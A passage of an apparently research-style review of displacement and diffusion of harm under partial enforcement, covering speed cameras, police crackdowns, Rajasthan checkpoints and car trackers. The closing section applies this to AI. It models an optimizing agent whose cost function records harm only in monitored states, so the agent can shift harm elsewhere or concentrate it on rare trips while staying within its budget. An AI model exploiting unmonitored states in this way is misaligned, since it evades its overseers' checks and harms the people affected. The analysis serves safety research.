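Removing a camera would be a good test of displacement. If the camera had moved speeding down the road, speeds there should fall after its removal, just as displaced crime in Philadelphia faded after the foot patrols ended. If it had only slowed drivers locally, speeds should rise at the old camera site and stay the same elsewhere. Removing cameras for reasons unrelated to a site's recent crashes, such as a budget cut or a political ban, also largely avoids regression to the mean.

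Tang mentions that Oxfordshire, the West Midlands and several other British areas had to switch off their cameras after cuts to road safety grants, but measured only what happened when cameras were installed. Ontario's ban on speed cameras is a chance to study what happens when they are removed. Researchers would need speeds from before the ban, at the cameras and a kilometre or two beyond them, and speeds from similar roads that never had a camera.

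In a 2010 report for the RAC Foundation, a British motoring charity, Allsop predicted that speeds and accidents would rise if cameras were removed. The prediction is reasonable for roads close to a camera, but it is based on studies of cameras in use rather than measurements taken after cameras were removed.

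## How average-speed cameras change the driver's choice

Average-speed cameras time a car between two cameras, so the driver's speed along the whole stretch affects whether they are fined. Drivers therefore can't avoid a fine by braking only at the cameras.

To see why, divide the road between the cameras into short pieces:

elapsed time = d1 ÷ v1 + d2 ÷ v2 + d3 ÷ v3 + …

Each d is the length of a piece, and each v is the car's speed on it. The driver avoids a fine if the total time is at least the length of the whole section divided by the speed limit. A driver who gains time by speeding on one piece can therefore avoid a fine only by driving slowly enough on another to lose that time before the second camera.

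### Ten kilometres with each kind of camera

Suppose a driver would prefer to do 130 km/h on a 10 km road with a limit of 100 km/h. The trip takes 360 seconds at the limit and 277 at 130, so speeding saves 83 seconds.

With one point camera, the driver slows to 100 km/h for a kilometre around it and drives the other nine at 130 km/h. The trip takes 285 seconds, and the driver saves 75 of the 83 seconds (90%) that driving at 130 km/h the whole way would save.

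With average-speed cameras at both ends, the driver has to take at least 360 seconds. If the first 5 km are at 130, they take 138 seconds, which leaves 222 for the other 5 km. That means driving them at about 81 km/h, and the saving is zero. (The slow half is at 81 rather than 70 because the car spends longer on it, so it has more effect on the average.)

| Enforcement | Time for 10 km | Saving compared with the limit |
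|---|---|---|
| None | 277 seconds | 83 seconds |
| One point camera | 285 seconds | 75 seconds |
| Average-speed cameras | 360 seconds | 0 |

A long row of point cameras could have the same effect. If the driver slows down for a kilometre at each one, ten evenly spaced cameras would remove all the time saved by speeding. *Effectiveness of speed cameras in reducing speed* (Amancio, Cecy Gadda and colleagues, 2026), a review of 94 studies, cites evidence from Iran that drivers brake and accelerate less where point cameras are close together. This may be because repeated braking and accelerating is tedious.

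### What drivers can still do

With average-speed cameras, a driver can still speed on part of the section. Someone stuck behind a lorry at 80 km/h for the first 3 km can drive the remaining 7 km at 112 km/h and still average 100. A driver who stops at a service area for a minute and a half can drive the whole section at 130. Drivers who speed for enjoyment, rather than to arrive early, may also accept a slow stretch so they can drive fast on another.

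Uneven driving could be much more dangerous than driving at a steady 100 km/h. Amancio and colleagues quote a World Health Organization estimate that each extra 1 km/h raises the risk of a fatal accident by 4% to 5%. If 4% held at every speed, driving half the distance at 130 km/h and half at 81 km/h would carry about 86% more risk than a steady 100 km/h. The estimate probably doesn't hold over such a wide range, but the example shows why an average within the limit doesn't guarantee safe driving. However, drivers who only want to save time have no reason to vary their speed this way.

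Drivers can also leave the monitored section before the second camera. Owen, Ursachi and Allsop (2016), in *The Effectiveness of Average Speed Cameras in Great Britain*, note that a section should not have many entrances and exits, because the system detects only vehicles that pass both cameras.

Most authorities also tolerate a little speeding. In *A Review of International Speed Enforcement Policies and Practices*, Soole, Watson and Fleiter report that the Netherlands, which introduced average-speed cameras in 1997, publicizes a tolerance of 7 km/h on roads with limits up to 100 km/h. In the example, a driver who averaged 107 km/h would save 24 seconds, or 28% of the full time saving. Soole and colleagues cite studies suggesting that many drivers choose their speed based on the tolerance they think applies.

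The remaining option is to speed after the second camera. Average-speed cameras give drivers more reason to do this than a point camera does, because they delay the driver in the example by 83 seconds instead of 8. To recover all of that time over the next 10 km, the driver would have to average 186 km/h, which few people would try. Over the next 50 km, however, the driver would only have to average 138 km/h instead of the usual 130. Displaced speeding could therefore be a small increase in speed over a long distance, which is harder to detect than a large increase just after the camera.

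### Speeds inside and beyond the section

De Pauw, Daniels and colleagues (2014), in *Automated section speed control on motorways*, studied how average-speed cameras affected speeds on a three-lane motorway in Flanders with a limit of 120 km/h. The cameras covered two 7.4 km sections, one in each direction, and the researchers measured speeds from 6 km before each section to 6 km after it. They compared one week in March 2012 with one week in April 2013, the month after the cameras were installed, and used other locations to adjust for general trends.

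The same researchers used a similar method to study the two Flemish point cameras with the V-shaped speed profiles described earlier, so the results are unusually easy to compare.

| Result | Average-speed cameras | Point cameras |
|---|---|---|
| Average speed | −5.8 km/h within the section | −6.4 km/h at the camera |
| Odds of exceeding the limit | −74% | −80% |
| Odds of exceeding it by more than 10% | −86% | −86% |
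| Speeds further away | Lower both before and after the section | Little or no reduction |

(A 74% fall in the odds is not a 74% fall in the share of drivers who speed. If 40% had been speeding, it would leave about 15%.)

Drivers slowed down by about as much with both types of camera, but average-speed cameras kept them slow for more than 7 km. Drivers did not speed up afterwards to compensate, at least within 6 km. The cameras added about 11 seconds to the trip of someone who used to drive at 120 km/h, so there was little time to make up.

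It's less clear that the cameras caused the lower speeds outside the sections. Drivers approaching the first camera might have slowed early or remembered it from previous trips. But something else could have reduced speeds along the whole motorway, including the part after the second camera. The second measurement also came only weeks after installation, and De Pauw calls for research on whether the effect lasts and whether it extends beyond 6 km.

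Fixed measuring points can miss what drivers do between them. To avoid this problem, Vanlommel, Houbraken and colleagues (2015), in *An evaluation of section control based on floating car data*, used position data from moving vehicles on two Belgian highways. Speeding fell over the whole length of the enforced sections, whereas fixed cameras had only a local effect. Differences in speed between vehicles were also much smaller than on similar stretches without enforcement. If many drivers had alternated between fast and slow driving, speeding should have persisted in some parts of the section.

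Amancio and colleagues summarize similar results from Italy. On rural roads with an 80 km/h limit, Montella and colleagues found that average speeds fell by 10% for cars and 5% for heavy vehicles. The standard deviation of speeds, a measure of how much they vary, fell by 26% for cars and 20% for heavy vehicles. Punzo and colleagues reported an 11% fall in average speed at four sites and a 66% fall in speeding. However, they used each vehicle's average speed over the section, which can't show whether the driver sped on part of it.

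Amancio and colleagues tabulate only ten studies of average-speed cameras, and the size of the effect varies. In South Korea, speeds were 10.7 km/h lower with the cameras. A Polish study found a difference of 11.6% on roads with a 90 km/h limit and 5.4% on roads with a 50 km/h limit. Both studies compared different places rather than the same places before and after installation, so the roads themselves may explain some of the difference. In Lithuania, a before-and-after study of 25 sites found that speeding fell by 10.9%.

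### Crashes on British roads

Early studies of crashes were poor. Owen and colleagues cite a 2013 review by Soole and colleagues, which found that none of the evaluations it covered had used comparison sites and few had accounted for regression to the mean. Manufacturers or the authorities running the cameras had carried out most of the evaluations. Some British road safety partnerships had claimed falls of up to 82% in serious collisions or injuries.

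Owen and colleagues identified 51 permanent sites in Great Britain and analysed 25 of them, totalling 294 km. They left out sites where the speed limit had changed or the police had already been using speed cameras, because they could not have separated the effects of these from the effect of the new system. They then compared monthly collisions at the remaining sites since 1990 with those on about 13,000 km of similar roads in the same areas.

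Authorities usually chose a site after studying about three years of its collisions. During those years, fatal and serious collisions were 25% more frequent than in the rest of the period before installation. Owen and colleagues excluded those years from the comparison to reduce the effect of regression to the mean.

After this correction, fatal and serious collisions fell by 36% (95% confidence interval 25% to 46%), and all injury collisions fell by 16% (9% to 22%). A simple before-and-after comparison, which used only the sites with three full years of later data, had shown falls of 50% and 25% respectively.

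Owen and colleagues had to estimate the selection period for 11 of the 25 sites, and they acknowledge that the correction may not have removed all regression to the mean. The comparison roads were in the same official class, such as A-roads, but may have differed in traffic or layout.

Two smaller groups of sites help separate the cameras' effect from regression to the mean. At a few sites, authorities had considered average-speed cameras but rejected them as too expensive. Collisions there fell by only 3% relative to comparison roads, which could be chance. At two other sites, authorities had installed cameras to protect structures such as bridges and tunnels, so an unusually bad crash record could not have influenced the choice. Injury collisions there fell by a statistically significant 24%. Two sites are not many, but this is good evidence that regression to the mean does not explain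 the whole benefit.

The British study can't show whether crashes moved down the road. Its sites extended only 15 seconds' driving time beyond the cameras at each end, or about 200 metres on a road with a 30 mph limit.

### Crashes in Norway, within and beyond the section

*Evaluation of the crash effects of section control* (Høye, 2014) compared crash records at 14 Norwegian sites from the three years before installation and an average of 1.8 years after. It used the empirical Bayes method to correct for regression to the mean.

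The number of people killed or severely injured fell by 49%, or by up to 54% under different assumptions. Injury crashes fell by 12–22%, but the fall was not statistically significant, and Høye estimated that a significant result would have required at least five times as many sites. The 49% fall was significant, but it is based on people rather than crashes, so one bad crash can have a large effect on it. At one of the sites, five people had died in a single crash before the cameras were installed.

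Høye also found that injury crashes fell by 46% on the 3 km of road after each section. Crashes should have increased there if drivers had been making up for lost time. This is the most direct evidence against displaced crashes, and Høye concludes that few drivers probably compensated by speeding more than they otherwise would have.

The 46% figure is suspiciously large, though, because it's hard to see why cameras would prevent a greater share of injury crashes after the section than inside it. Some of the fall is probably due to chance or another cause. The sites may also have given drivers little opportunity to speed up. Eight were in tunnels, seven of them under the sea, and most of the tunnel sites covered steep downhill stretches. Drivers who reach the bottom of an undersea tunnel still have to climb out, and speeding is harder uphill. Flat, open motorways would be a better test of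 whether drivers speed up after the section.

Average-speed cameras might lead drivers to watch the speedometer instead of the road. Høye thinks this is unlikely to have cancelled the benefits, since casualties fell by more than the change in speeds would predict. But that difference could also mean that the estimated fall in casualties is too high.

### Are they better than point cameras?

*How effective are speed cameras and average speed checks?*, a factsheet from the Dutch road safety institute SWOV, concludes that average-speed cameras prevent more crashes than other speed cameras. It cites two meta-analyses. In one, speed cameras reduced all crashes by 19% and serious and fatal crashes by 21%. In the other, average-speed cameras reduced all crashes by 30% and serious and fatal crashes by 56%.

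The figures for average-speed cameras match those in Høye's meta-analysis, but that analysis had only five estimates from four studies for these cameras, compared with 63 estimates from 15 studies for point cameras. Høye found no sign that publication bias or regression to the mean had affected the average-speed results, but five estimates are too few for such checks to be very informative.

Authorities also tend to use the two systems on different roads. Average-speed cameras suit long stretches with few junctions, while most of the British point cameras in Tang's study were on roads with a 30 mph limit. If cameras prevent more crashes on one kind of road than another, the average crash reductions could differ even if the two systems were equally effective on the same road.

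British estimates don't clearly show that average-speed cameras reduce collisions by a larger percentage than point cameras. Tang estimated that collisions fell by 20% within 500 metres of a point camera, while Owen and colleagues found a 16% fall with average-speed cameras. Transport & Mobility Leuven's *The Impact of Trajectory Speed Control* reports a similar fall in accidents in Belgium, of about 15%.

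Average-speed cameras have the advantage of reducing collisions along a much longer stretch of road than a point camera does. Suppose a 10 km road has one injury collision per kilometre each year. A point camera that prevents 20% of the collisions on one kilometre prevents 0.2 a year, while average-speed cameras that prevent 16% along the whole road prevent 1.6. If the point camera is on a kilometre with three times as many collisions as each of the others, and the total stays at ten, it prevents 0.5 a year, which is still fewer than 1.6.

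Cost used to be a good reason to choose point cameras anyway. According to Owen and colleagues, a permanent average-speed system cost up to £1.5 million per mile in 2000, but about £100,000 per mile by 2016.

The best comparison would come from roads that have had point cameras and average-speed cameras at different times. Eight of the 14 Norwegian sites had point cameras before average-speed cameras. But Høye estimated the effect of average-speed cameras compared with no cameras, and so adjusted for the assumed effect of the old ones. Her results are therefore unsuitable for comparing the two systems directly, and the British study excluded such sites.

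More of these sites should become available, because Owen and colleagues expect average-speed cameras to replace some ageing point cameras. If the elapsed-time argument is right, speeds on those roads should fall most between the old camera positions, where drivers used to accelerate, and could rise slightly at the old positions.

### The trial in New South Wales

New South Wales has used average-speed cameras for trucks and buses since 2010 but initially did not enforce them for cars. About 80% of serious crashes and deaths on the state's 31 camera-equipped sections did not involve trucks, according to the NRMA, an Australian motoring organization. In May 2025 the state began a trial for cars on 15 km and 16 km sections of two highways. Most speeding drivers received only a warning letter until fines began in July.

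The NSW Government's *Nothing average about speed reduction camera trial as speeding rates nearly halved* reports early results from two sites. At the first, one in 146 cars was speeding in May and one in 317 in July, a fall of 54%. At the second, on the Hume Highway, the rate fell 36%, from one in 138 to one in 214. Drivers were already getting warnings in May, so these figures compare fines with warnings rather than with no enforcement, and two months are too few to rule out ordinary variation.

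After a year, the state's transport agency claimed a 76% improvement in compliance and extended the trial. The NRMA's report of this omits the baseline, but it gives fewer than 2,200 offences a month across both sites and, since the trial began, more than six million checks of drivers who were obeying the limit. These figures suggest that roughly one car in 200 was speeding, a share about a third lower than in May 2025. The agency presumably used an earlier baseline or a different measure for its 76% figure.

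We also can't learn much about crashes from such a small trial. The two roads had six deaths and 33 serious injuries between 2018 and 2022, or about eight casualties a year. A fall from eight to five in one year could easily happen by chance, and some improvement is likely even if the cameras have no effect, because the state chose these roads partly for their poor safety record.

The transport agency expected the results of an independent review in October 2026. In a road safety plan published that month, the state promised to look at using average-speed cameras for cars more widely (Edwards, 2026, *Regional roads, e-bikes and speed cameras targeted in plan to halve road deaths*). The offence figures cover only driving between the cameras, so a wider programme would need separate speed measurements further along the road to show whether drivers make up the time there.

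## Whether people know where monitoring ends

Signs tell drivers when they are on a stretch with average-speed cameras. A burglar near a police patrol, or a driver on a road with hidden cameras, has to guess where the monitoring ends. Authorities can influence that guess by announcing where they will monitor, keeping the locations secret or changing them, and it isn't obvious which of these causes the least harm.

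### Secret or announced patrols

In *Speeding, Tax Fraud, and Teaching to the Test*, the economist Edward Lazear (2004) analysed the choice with a simple model. A road network has Z miles, and G police officers can each watch one mile. Speeding is worth V per mile to a driver, and the fine for getting caught is K, which is more than V.

Suppose G officers each watch one mile of a Z-mile road, the fine for speeding is K, and speeding on a mile is worth V to a driver. If the officers' locations are random and secret, the chance of meeting one on any given mile is G/Z, so the expected fine for speeding on that mile is KG/Z. Because this is the same for every mile, drivers speed everywhere if KG/Z is less than V and nowhere if it is more. If the police announce the locations, drivers obey the limit on the G watched miles and speed on the other Z − G.

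Suppose there are 100 miles of road, the fine is 100 and speeding is worth 20 per mile.

| Officers | Expected fine per mile if locations are secret | Miles with speeding, secret locations | Miles with speeding, announced locations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 100 | 90 |
| 30 | 30 | 0 | 70 |

The better policy changes from announcing officers' locations to keeping them secret at G = VZ/K, which is 20 officers here. With ten officers, secrecy doesn't reduce speeding, but announcing their locations prevents it on ten miles. Secrecy stops all speeding if there are 30 officers, and an announcement would bring it back on 70 miles. If locations are secret, officers beyond the first 20 don't reduce speeding any further.

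Police can also announce an area larger than they can fully watch. Lazear cites the California Highway Patrol, which announced before a holiday weekend in 2004 that it would look for drunk drivers along 250 miles of one motorway. In the model, ten officers could announce that they would be somewhere on 49 particular miles. The chance of meeting one there would be just over 20%, which is enough to stop speeding on all 49 miles instead of only ten.

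In Lazear's example, drivers know exactly how many officers there are but not where they are. With 30 officers in secret locations, nobody speeds on the 70 unwatched miles either, so the benefits diffuse without drivers making any mistake. Clarke and Weisburd's deterrence mechanism, by contrast, relied on offenders overestimating how far enforcement reaches.

Announced patrols don't displace speeding in this model, because drivers would have sped on the unwatched miles anyway. The model leaves out drivers who choose between roads or try to make up lost time. It also treats all drivers as identical, which is why speeding stops abruptly at 20 officers.

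### Publicized random crackdowns

In *A Theory of Optimal Random Crackdowns*, Eeckhout, Persico and Todd (2010) allow people to differ in how much they gain from an offence. They ask when police should watch some people much more closely, and tell them in advance, even though others look just as likely to offend.

In their example, 50 of 100 people would never offend, and the other 50 would offend unless they were certain to be caught. The police can check 50 people but can't tell the two kinds apart. If they check people at random, everyone has a 50% chance of being checked, and all 50 potential offenders offend. Now suppose half of each group has brown eyes, and the police announce that they will check everyone with brown eyes and nobody else. The 25 potential offenders with brown eyes are deterred, and the number of offences falls from 50 to 25.

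This works because, in the example, partial monitoring deters nobody and full monitoring deters everyone. More generally, concentrating police effort helps when a little monitoring deters hardly anyone but a lot deters many. If each extra bit of monitoring deters fewer people than the last, police should spread their effort evenly. Eeckhout and colleagues prove that police almost never need more than two levels of monitoring. They also criticize Lazear's version for leaving the second group unwatched, since some monitoring there is often better than none.

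The example works only if people can't change their eye colour. If the 25 deterred offenders could pass as blue-eyed, all 50 would offend again and the crackdown would achieve nothing. The case for publicized crackdowns is therefore strongest where people can't easily switch to the less watched group.

Eeckhout and colleagues tested the theory on motorways in the Belgian province of East Flanders, using police data on 6.5 million vehicles from 2000 to 2003. The police, who had two radar machines, announced in newspapers, on the radio and online which 30 to 40 km section of motorway they would monitor and during which six-hour period. They hid the machine and did not say which direction it would cover.

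On the two main motorways, an announcement raised a driver's estimated chance of passing a radar machine from about 1% or 2% to 20–24%. After adjusting for traffic, season and other conditions, the share of vehicles going fast enough for a ticket fell by 5–16% on one motorway and 8–10% on the other. On a third, shorter road, the fall was too small to distinguish from zero.

This is a weak response to such a large increase in risk. Perhaps many of the fastest drivers never heard the announcements or didn't care about the fine.

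Speeding did not fall on the other roads on days with an announcement. Eeckhout and colleagues present this as evidence against the idea that a crackdown simply reminds drivers about the police. The result also suggests that the benefits of monitoring don't spread to other places when people know where the extra monitoring is.

The researchers argue that few drivers would have switched roads. The alternatives were country roads with traffic lights and limits of 50 to 90 km/h, while slowing down by 20 km/h on the motorway added only about three minutes to the trip. This is plausible, but they had no data from the country roads. They also had no speed measurements from times when no radar machine was out.

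### Drink-driving checkpoints in Rajasthan

Drivers in the Indian state of Rajasthan had more convenient alternatives. *The Efficient Deployment of Police Resources* (Banerjee, Duflo and colleagues, 2024) reports a randomized experiment, conducted with the state's police, that compared a predictable crackdown on drunk driving with an unpredictable one. It covered 223 police stations, including 76 controls, in 2010 and 2011. Police had done almost no drunk-driving enforcement before. On 925 nights at control stations, surveyors saw only seven police checkpoints.

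Each local police chief first ranked the three best places to catch drunk drivers. The researchers then randomly assigned 75 stations to hold every checkpoint at the top-ranked place, on the same day each week where possible, and 72 to rotate among all three places on random days. They also randomly varied the number of checkpoints, from one to three a week, and the length of the crackdown, from one to three months. Checkpoints ran from 7 to 10 p.m. Drivers caught drunk temporarily lost their vehicles and usually had to pay a fine of about $50.

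The researchers counted accidents across each station's whole territory, including roads that never had a checkpoint. Their results therefore include accidents from any drunk driving that moved to another road in the territory. Most of the hot spots studies could not measure this kind of movement. The researchers also found no sign that accidents had moved to neighbouring stations' territories.

According to the paper's abstract, rotating checkpoints cut night accidents by 17% and night deaths by 25%. But the paper's tables show that these are averages for all 147 stations with checkpoints, fixed or rotating. At the stations with rotating checkpoints, accidents fell by 35% and deaths by 36%, although the fall in deaths was significant only at the 10% level. Those two figures are for checkpoints run by a station's own officers. At some stations, special teams from district headquarters ran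 the checkpoints instead. Including these stations, as the 17% and 25% averages do, would bring both falls to roughly 30%.

Neither accidents nor deaths fell significantly at the fixed stations. The difference between fixed and rotating stations was statistically significant for accidents but not for deaths.

The rotating checkpoints may have moved some accidents to the daytime. Daytime accidents at those stations rose by nearly half as much as night accidents fell. The rise could easily have been due to chance, but the study can't rule out that some people made their trips earlier.

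At fixed checkpoints, police caught about 0.1 fewer drunk drivers per checkpoint each week, a steep decline given an average of about 1.3. At rotating checkpoints, the number hardly changed. Since accidents had not clearly fallen around the fixed checkpoints, many of the drunk drivers no longer being caught there had probably found another route.

### The final check on the second road

In the week after each crackdown, police held one last checkpoint at the second-best place. The rotating stations had already used this place but the fixed stations had not, so for the fixed stations this check directly tested for displacement from the first road to the second.

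Police caught 63% fewer drunk drivers at rotating stations than at control stations, and 32% fewer at fixed stations, where displacement should have produced an increase. The checkpoints on the first road had apparently reduced drunk driving on the second as well.

The 32% figure is an average that could easily be due to chance. The evidence is stronger when the analysis allows for the time since a station's last regular checkpoint. That analysis implies that drunk driving on the second road was about two-thirds lower just after the crackdown, and that this benefit had disappeared after 39 days. But only about 60% of stations carried out the final check, and each did so only once, so the 39-day estimate comes from comparing different stations rather than following the same drivers.

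Traffic counts also suggest that drivers avoided the second road. However, traffic fell by far more than drunk drivers could account for, since they made up only 2% to 3% of it. Other drivers may have stayed away because they had no licence or didn't want the delay.

### How drivers learn where the police are

Accidents didn't clearly fall, which is puzzling if fixed checkpoints reduced drunk driving on both the first and second roads. Banerjee and colleagues explain this with a multi-armed bandit model, named after the problem of a gambler who faces several slot machines ("one-armed bandits") with unknown odds and can learn about a machine only by playing it.

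Each night, a driver who wants to drink chooses one of three roads or stays at home. The choice depends on how much the driver likes each road, the chance that a crackdown is still under way, and the chance of a checkpoint on each road during one. A driver who meets the police on one road learns that there is a crackdown, so every road seems riskier. But the driver can learn how often police check a particular road only by using it.

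The strength of a belief is the number of nights' experience it is worth. If a driver expects a checkpoint with probability m, and the belief is worth n nights, one more trip changes the estimate as follows:

new estimate = (m × n + 1) ÷ (n + 1) after meeting a checkpoint

new estimate = (m × n) ÷ (n + 1) after meeting none

Banerjee and colleagues estimated m and n for each road from arrests and accidents. The last two columns of the table apply the formula to their estimates.

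| Road | Expected chance of a checkpoint during a crackdown | Strength of belief | After one trip without a checkpoint | After one trip with a checkpoint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 14.5% | About 0 nights | About 0% | About 100% |
| Second | 11.9% | 8.3 nights | 10.6% | 21.4% |
| Third | 6.2% | About 0 nights | About 0% | About 100% |

Suppose a driver meets a fixed checkpoint on the first road. The driver now thinks the second road is dangerous too, and has little reason to try it because a single trip would hardly change that belief. On the third road, one trip without a checkpoint is enough to convince the driver that it is safe. In the simulations with fixed checkpoints, drunk driving therefore fell on all three roads at first, but soon rose again on the third.

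The estimates also explain why the benefit on the second road faded. Drivers believed that a crackdown had about a 21% chance of ending each night, probably because earlier traffic campaigns had lasted only one or two nights. On the model's scale, the expected penalty for driving drunk on the second road starts at about 8,600 and shrinks by 21% a night. After 39 nights it is about 1, small enough to be outweighed by ordinary variation in how much someone wants to go out. This matches the 39 days from the final checks, but it doesn't independently confirm the model, because the researchers used those checks to estimate it.

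The evidence for the third road is much weaker. Fixed stations had no planned checkpoints there, so the rebound was simulated, not observed. At stations that did check the third road, police caught slightly more drunk drivers there when there had been more checkpoints on the other roads, but the difference was significant only at the 10% level.

The key difference between the second and third roads is also uncertain. The estimate of 8.3 nights has a standard error of 10, which is too imprecise to establish that drivers held firmer beliefs about the second road. The model plausibly explains why the same checkpoint could cause both diffusion and displacement, but it hasn't been proven.

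### The best policy depends on what drivers expect

Banerjee and colleagues used the model to search for the best way to allocate 20 checkpoints over 120 days. They compared drivers who held the beliefs estimated in Rajasthan to drivers who knew the police's strategy accurately from long experience.

| Drivers' beliefs | Do police announce the start? | Best length | Share of checkpoints on the first road | Fall in drunk driving |
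|---|---|---|---|---|
| As estimated in Rajasthan | No | 100 days | 40% | 67% |
| As estimated in Rajasthan | Yes | 105 days | 40% | 72% |
| Accurate | No | 20 days | 90% | 97% |
| Accurate | Yes | More than 22 days | Anywhere from 5% to 95% | About 100% |

When drivers don't expect police on the quieter roads, the police have to go there often enough to change their minds. Once drivers know they could be stopped on any road, two of the 20 checkpoints are enough to maintain that belief, and the other 18 can go to the busiest road, where the most drivers will see that a crackdown has begun. The police still can't abandon the quieter roads, because experienced drivers would notice and move there.

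The predicted falls are too large to rely on, because they depend on drivers being extremely afraid of a checkpoint, and the estimate of that fear is very imprecise. Police in the experiment also carried out only 63% of the checkpoints that surveyors went to see. When the researchers allowed for missed checkpoints, the predicted fall with Rajasthan's existing beliefs was 25%.

Banerjee and colleagues compare the last row to what American police forces do when they publish the time and place of a checkpoint in advance. But drivers who know the exact junction can avoid it. In the model, an announcement works so well because drivers learn that a crackdown has begun but not where the police will be.

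### Hidden and visible car trackers

Studies of Lojack in two countries suggest how much it matters whether offenders can see which targets are protected. Lojack is a hidden radio transmitter that lets police find a stolen car. In the United States, nothing on the outside of a car showed whether it had one, so thieves had no reason to avoid particular cars but some reason to steal fewer cars overall.

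Ayres and Levitt (1998), in *Measuring Positive Externalities from Unobservable Victim Precaution*, found that car theft fell sharply in central cities where Lojack was available and more modestly in the rest of the state. Other crimes did not change much, which is some evidence that the thieves had not switched to them.

Ayres and Levitt estimated that in high-crime areas, the benefit to society of an additional Lojack was fifteen times its cost, but that its owner received less than 10% of that benefit. Hidden protection therefore has the drawback that few people will pay for something that mostly protects their neighbours.

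In Mexico, Ford put Lojack in certain new models in only some states. The list of models was public, so thieves could tell which cars to avoid. Gonzalez-Navarro (2013) found in *Deterrence and Geographical Externalities in Auto Theft* that the theft risk for these cars fell by 48%, but thefts equal to 18% of the reduction moved to the same models in states where they had no Lojack.

So most of the prevented thefts did not reappear among those cars, even though thieves knew which cars were protected. Moving to another state takes effort, but the same models there may have been the closest substitutes for thieves who already had buyers for them. The contrast with the United States fits the theory, but the two countries differ in many other ways, including how the police respond to a stolen car.

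### Hidden and visible speed cameras

New Zealand came closer to a direct comparison of hidden and visible cameras. Since 1993, its police had used visible mobile cameras only in signposted "speed camera areas", most of which had a record of speed-related crashes. In the late 1990s, one of the country's four police regions began hiding its cameras on roads with a 100 km/h limit, while the other three kept theirs visible.

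*The relative effectiveness of a hidden versus a visible speed camera programme* (Keall, Povey and Frith, 2001) found that the hidden cameras reduced speeds and crashes on 100 km/h roads generally, whereas visible cameras had mainly worked in the camera areas. The *Hidden speed camera trial evaluation report* found that, compared with the rest of the country, average speeds fell by 3.2 km/h at camera sites and 1.6 km/h on all open roads, while crashes on open roads fell by 11% and casualties by 19%.

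The fall occurred on all roads, even though the police still used the hidden cameras only in the signposted areas. A driver who knew this rule and trusted the signs could have sped everywhere else without risking a camera fine. Either many drivers didn't know the rule, or they found it easier to slow down in general than to watch for signs.

It's hard to say how much of this was due to hiding the cameras, because the trial also came with publicity and a fourfold rise in tickets. Keall and colleagues found in *Further results from a trial comparing a hidden speed camera programme with visible camera operation* that the benefits lasted two years, but they could not separate the effect of concealment from the effect of the extra tickets. Concealment caused some of the extra tickets, though, because drivers couldn't brake for cameras they didn't see.

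Even visible cameras can be unpredictable if they move among many sites. New Zealand's Office of the Auditor-General later examined the national programme, which had 44 cameras and more than 1,200 sites. Together, the cameras ran for about 74,000 hours a year, so the average site had a camera less than 1% of the time. But many operators chose their own sites and could favour convenient ones, so drivers could learn where to expect cameras.

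The Auditor-General contrasted this with Queensland, Australia, where a computer gave operators three sites to choose from before each shift. The computer was more likely to pick dangerous sites, but it could pick any site. Queensland also put its signs at the cameras, which showed drivers that enforcement was real but told them about a camera only once they had passed it and could no longer avoid it.

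In a simulator, researchers can change what drivers can see and keep everything else the same. Marciano and colleagues had 58 people drive the same 24 km route on three different days, past ten speed cameras. Half could see the cameras, while the other half knew only that cameras were hidden somewhere on the route. Some heard a camera click as soon as they were caught, and others got an email about two days later.

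| Median speed | Visible cameras | Hidden cameras |
|---|---|---|
| Where the limit was 50 km/h | 82.8 km/h | 52.6 km/h |
| Where the limit was 90 km/h | 101.3 km/h | 84.6 km/h |

Drivers with visible cameras slowed to about 52 km/h near the cameras in the 50 km/h zones and drove at about 88 km/h between them. By the third day they were driving faster between the cameras than on the first, presumably because they had learned where the cameras were. Drivers with hidden cameras and delayed feedback sped on the first day and slowed down after the feedback email. Drivers with hidden cameras and immediate feedback roughly kept to the limit from the start.

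The simulator probably exaggerates the difference. Nobody could get hurt, and participants knew that driving faster could earn them a bonus. A median of 83 km/h in a 50 km/h zone is unusually high, and Marciano and colleagues suggest that some drivers may have mistaken the limit. Ten cameras in 24 km is also a lot, so drivers who couldn't see them had good reason to be careful. Because nobody drove the route without cameras, the study can't show whether visible cameras made people drive faster between them than they otherwise would have.

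The Global Road Safety Partnership's review *Use of marked vs unmarked road policing vehicles and rates of offence* (2026) also concludes that visible enforcement is effective locally, while covert or unpredictable enforcement is better at reducing speeding and crashes over a wider area. It recommends combining the two.

### How much beliefs explain

Beliefs about where monitoring ends explain diffusion better than they explain displacement. Fear of being caught can improve behaviour even in an unmonitored place, but knowing that a place is unmonitored doesn't give anyone a new reason to cause harm there. The Belgian drivers knew which section had extra monitoring, and there is no clear evidence that they sped more on the others. Harm moves only if people also have a substitute, such as another road home or the same model of car in another state.

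Beliefs also can't explain every case of diffusion. In Jersey City, crime may have fallen nearby because police had jailed some of the offenders.

False beliefs about where monitoring ends don't last without some enforcement to support them. Drivers in Rajasthan seem to have returned to the second road within about six weeks. Authorities that want people to think they could be caught anywhere probably have to catch some of them in unexpected places.

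Almost none of these studies measured beliefs, which is the main weakness in this evidence. Banerjee and colleagues inferred what drivers expected from where police caught them, then used those expectations to explain the same behaviour. Their method also suits a district with three main roads much better than a city such as Bogotá, where a thief could move to any of dozens of streets. Researchers could test beliefs more directly by asking drivers, before and during a crackdown, how likely they think they are to meet the police on each road, then checking whether the roads they consider safe from police are the ones where drunk driving increases.

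## What theory predicts for an AI agent penalized in only some states

The designers of an AI agent write down its reward and cost functions, whereas researchers have to guess why a burglar goes home or a driver keeps to the limit. Researchers can therefore calculate what an optimizing agent, one that always selects the best-scoring behaviour, would do if the cost function penalized harm in only some states. Trained agents aren't perfect optimizers, so the calculation predicts the direction in which training pushes them, but not exactly how they will behave.

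### Reward with a limit on cost

The usual framework is the constrained Markov decision process, which *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) traces to work by Altman in 1999. At each step the agent is in some state s and takes an action a, which brings a reward r(s, a) and a cost c(s, a). The next state depends only on s and a, possibly with some randomness. A rule for choosing actions is a policy, and the agent looks for the policy that solves this problem:

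maximize the expected total of r(s, a), subject to: expected total of c(s, a) ≤ d

Here d is the budget. For the delivery robot, the reward might count parcels delivered, and the cost might count how often it passes too close to someone. A problem can also have several costs, each with its own limit, as in *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (2025).

Designers could instead subtract a penalty for harm from the reward, but then a large enough reward would outweigh any amount of harm. A budget limits harm regardless of the reward, but only on average. *From Cumulative Constraints to Adaptive Runtime Safety Control for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that a policy can stay within its budget and still take some unsafe actions. With a budget of 1 unit of harm per trip, the robot could do 100 units on one trip in a hundred and none on the others.

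With partial coverage, the cost that counts against the agent differs from the harm it does:

recorded cost = true harm in covered states, and 0 everywhere else

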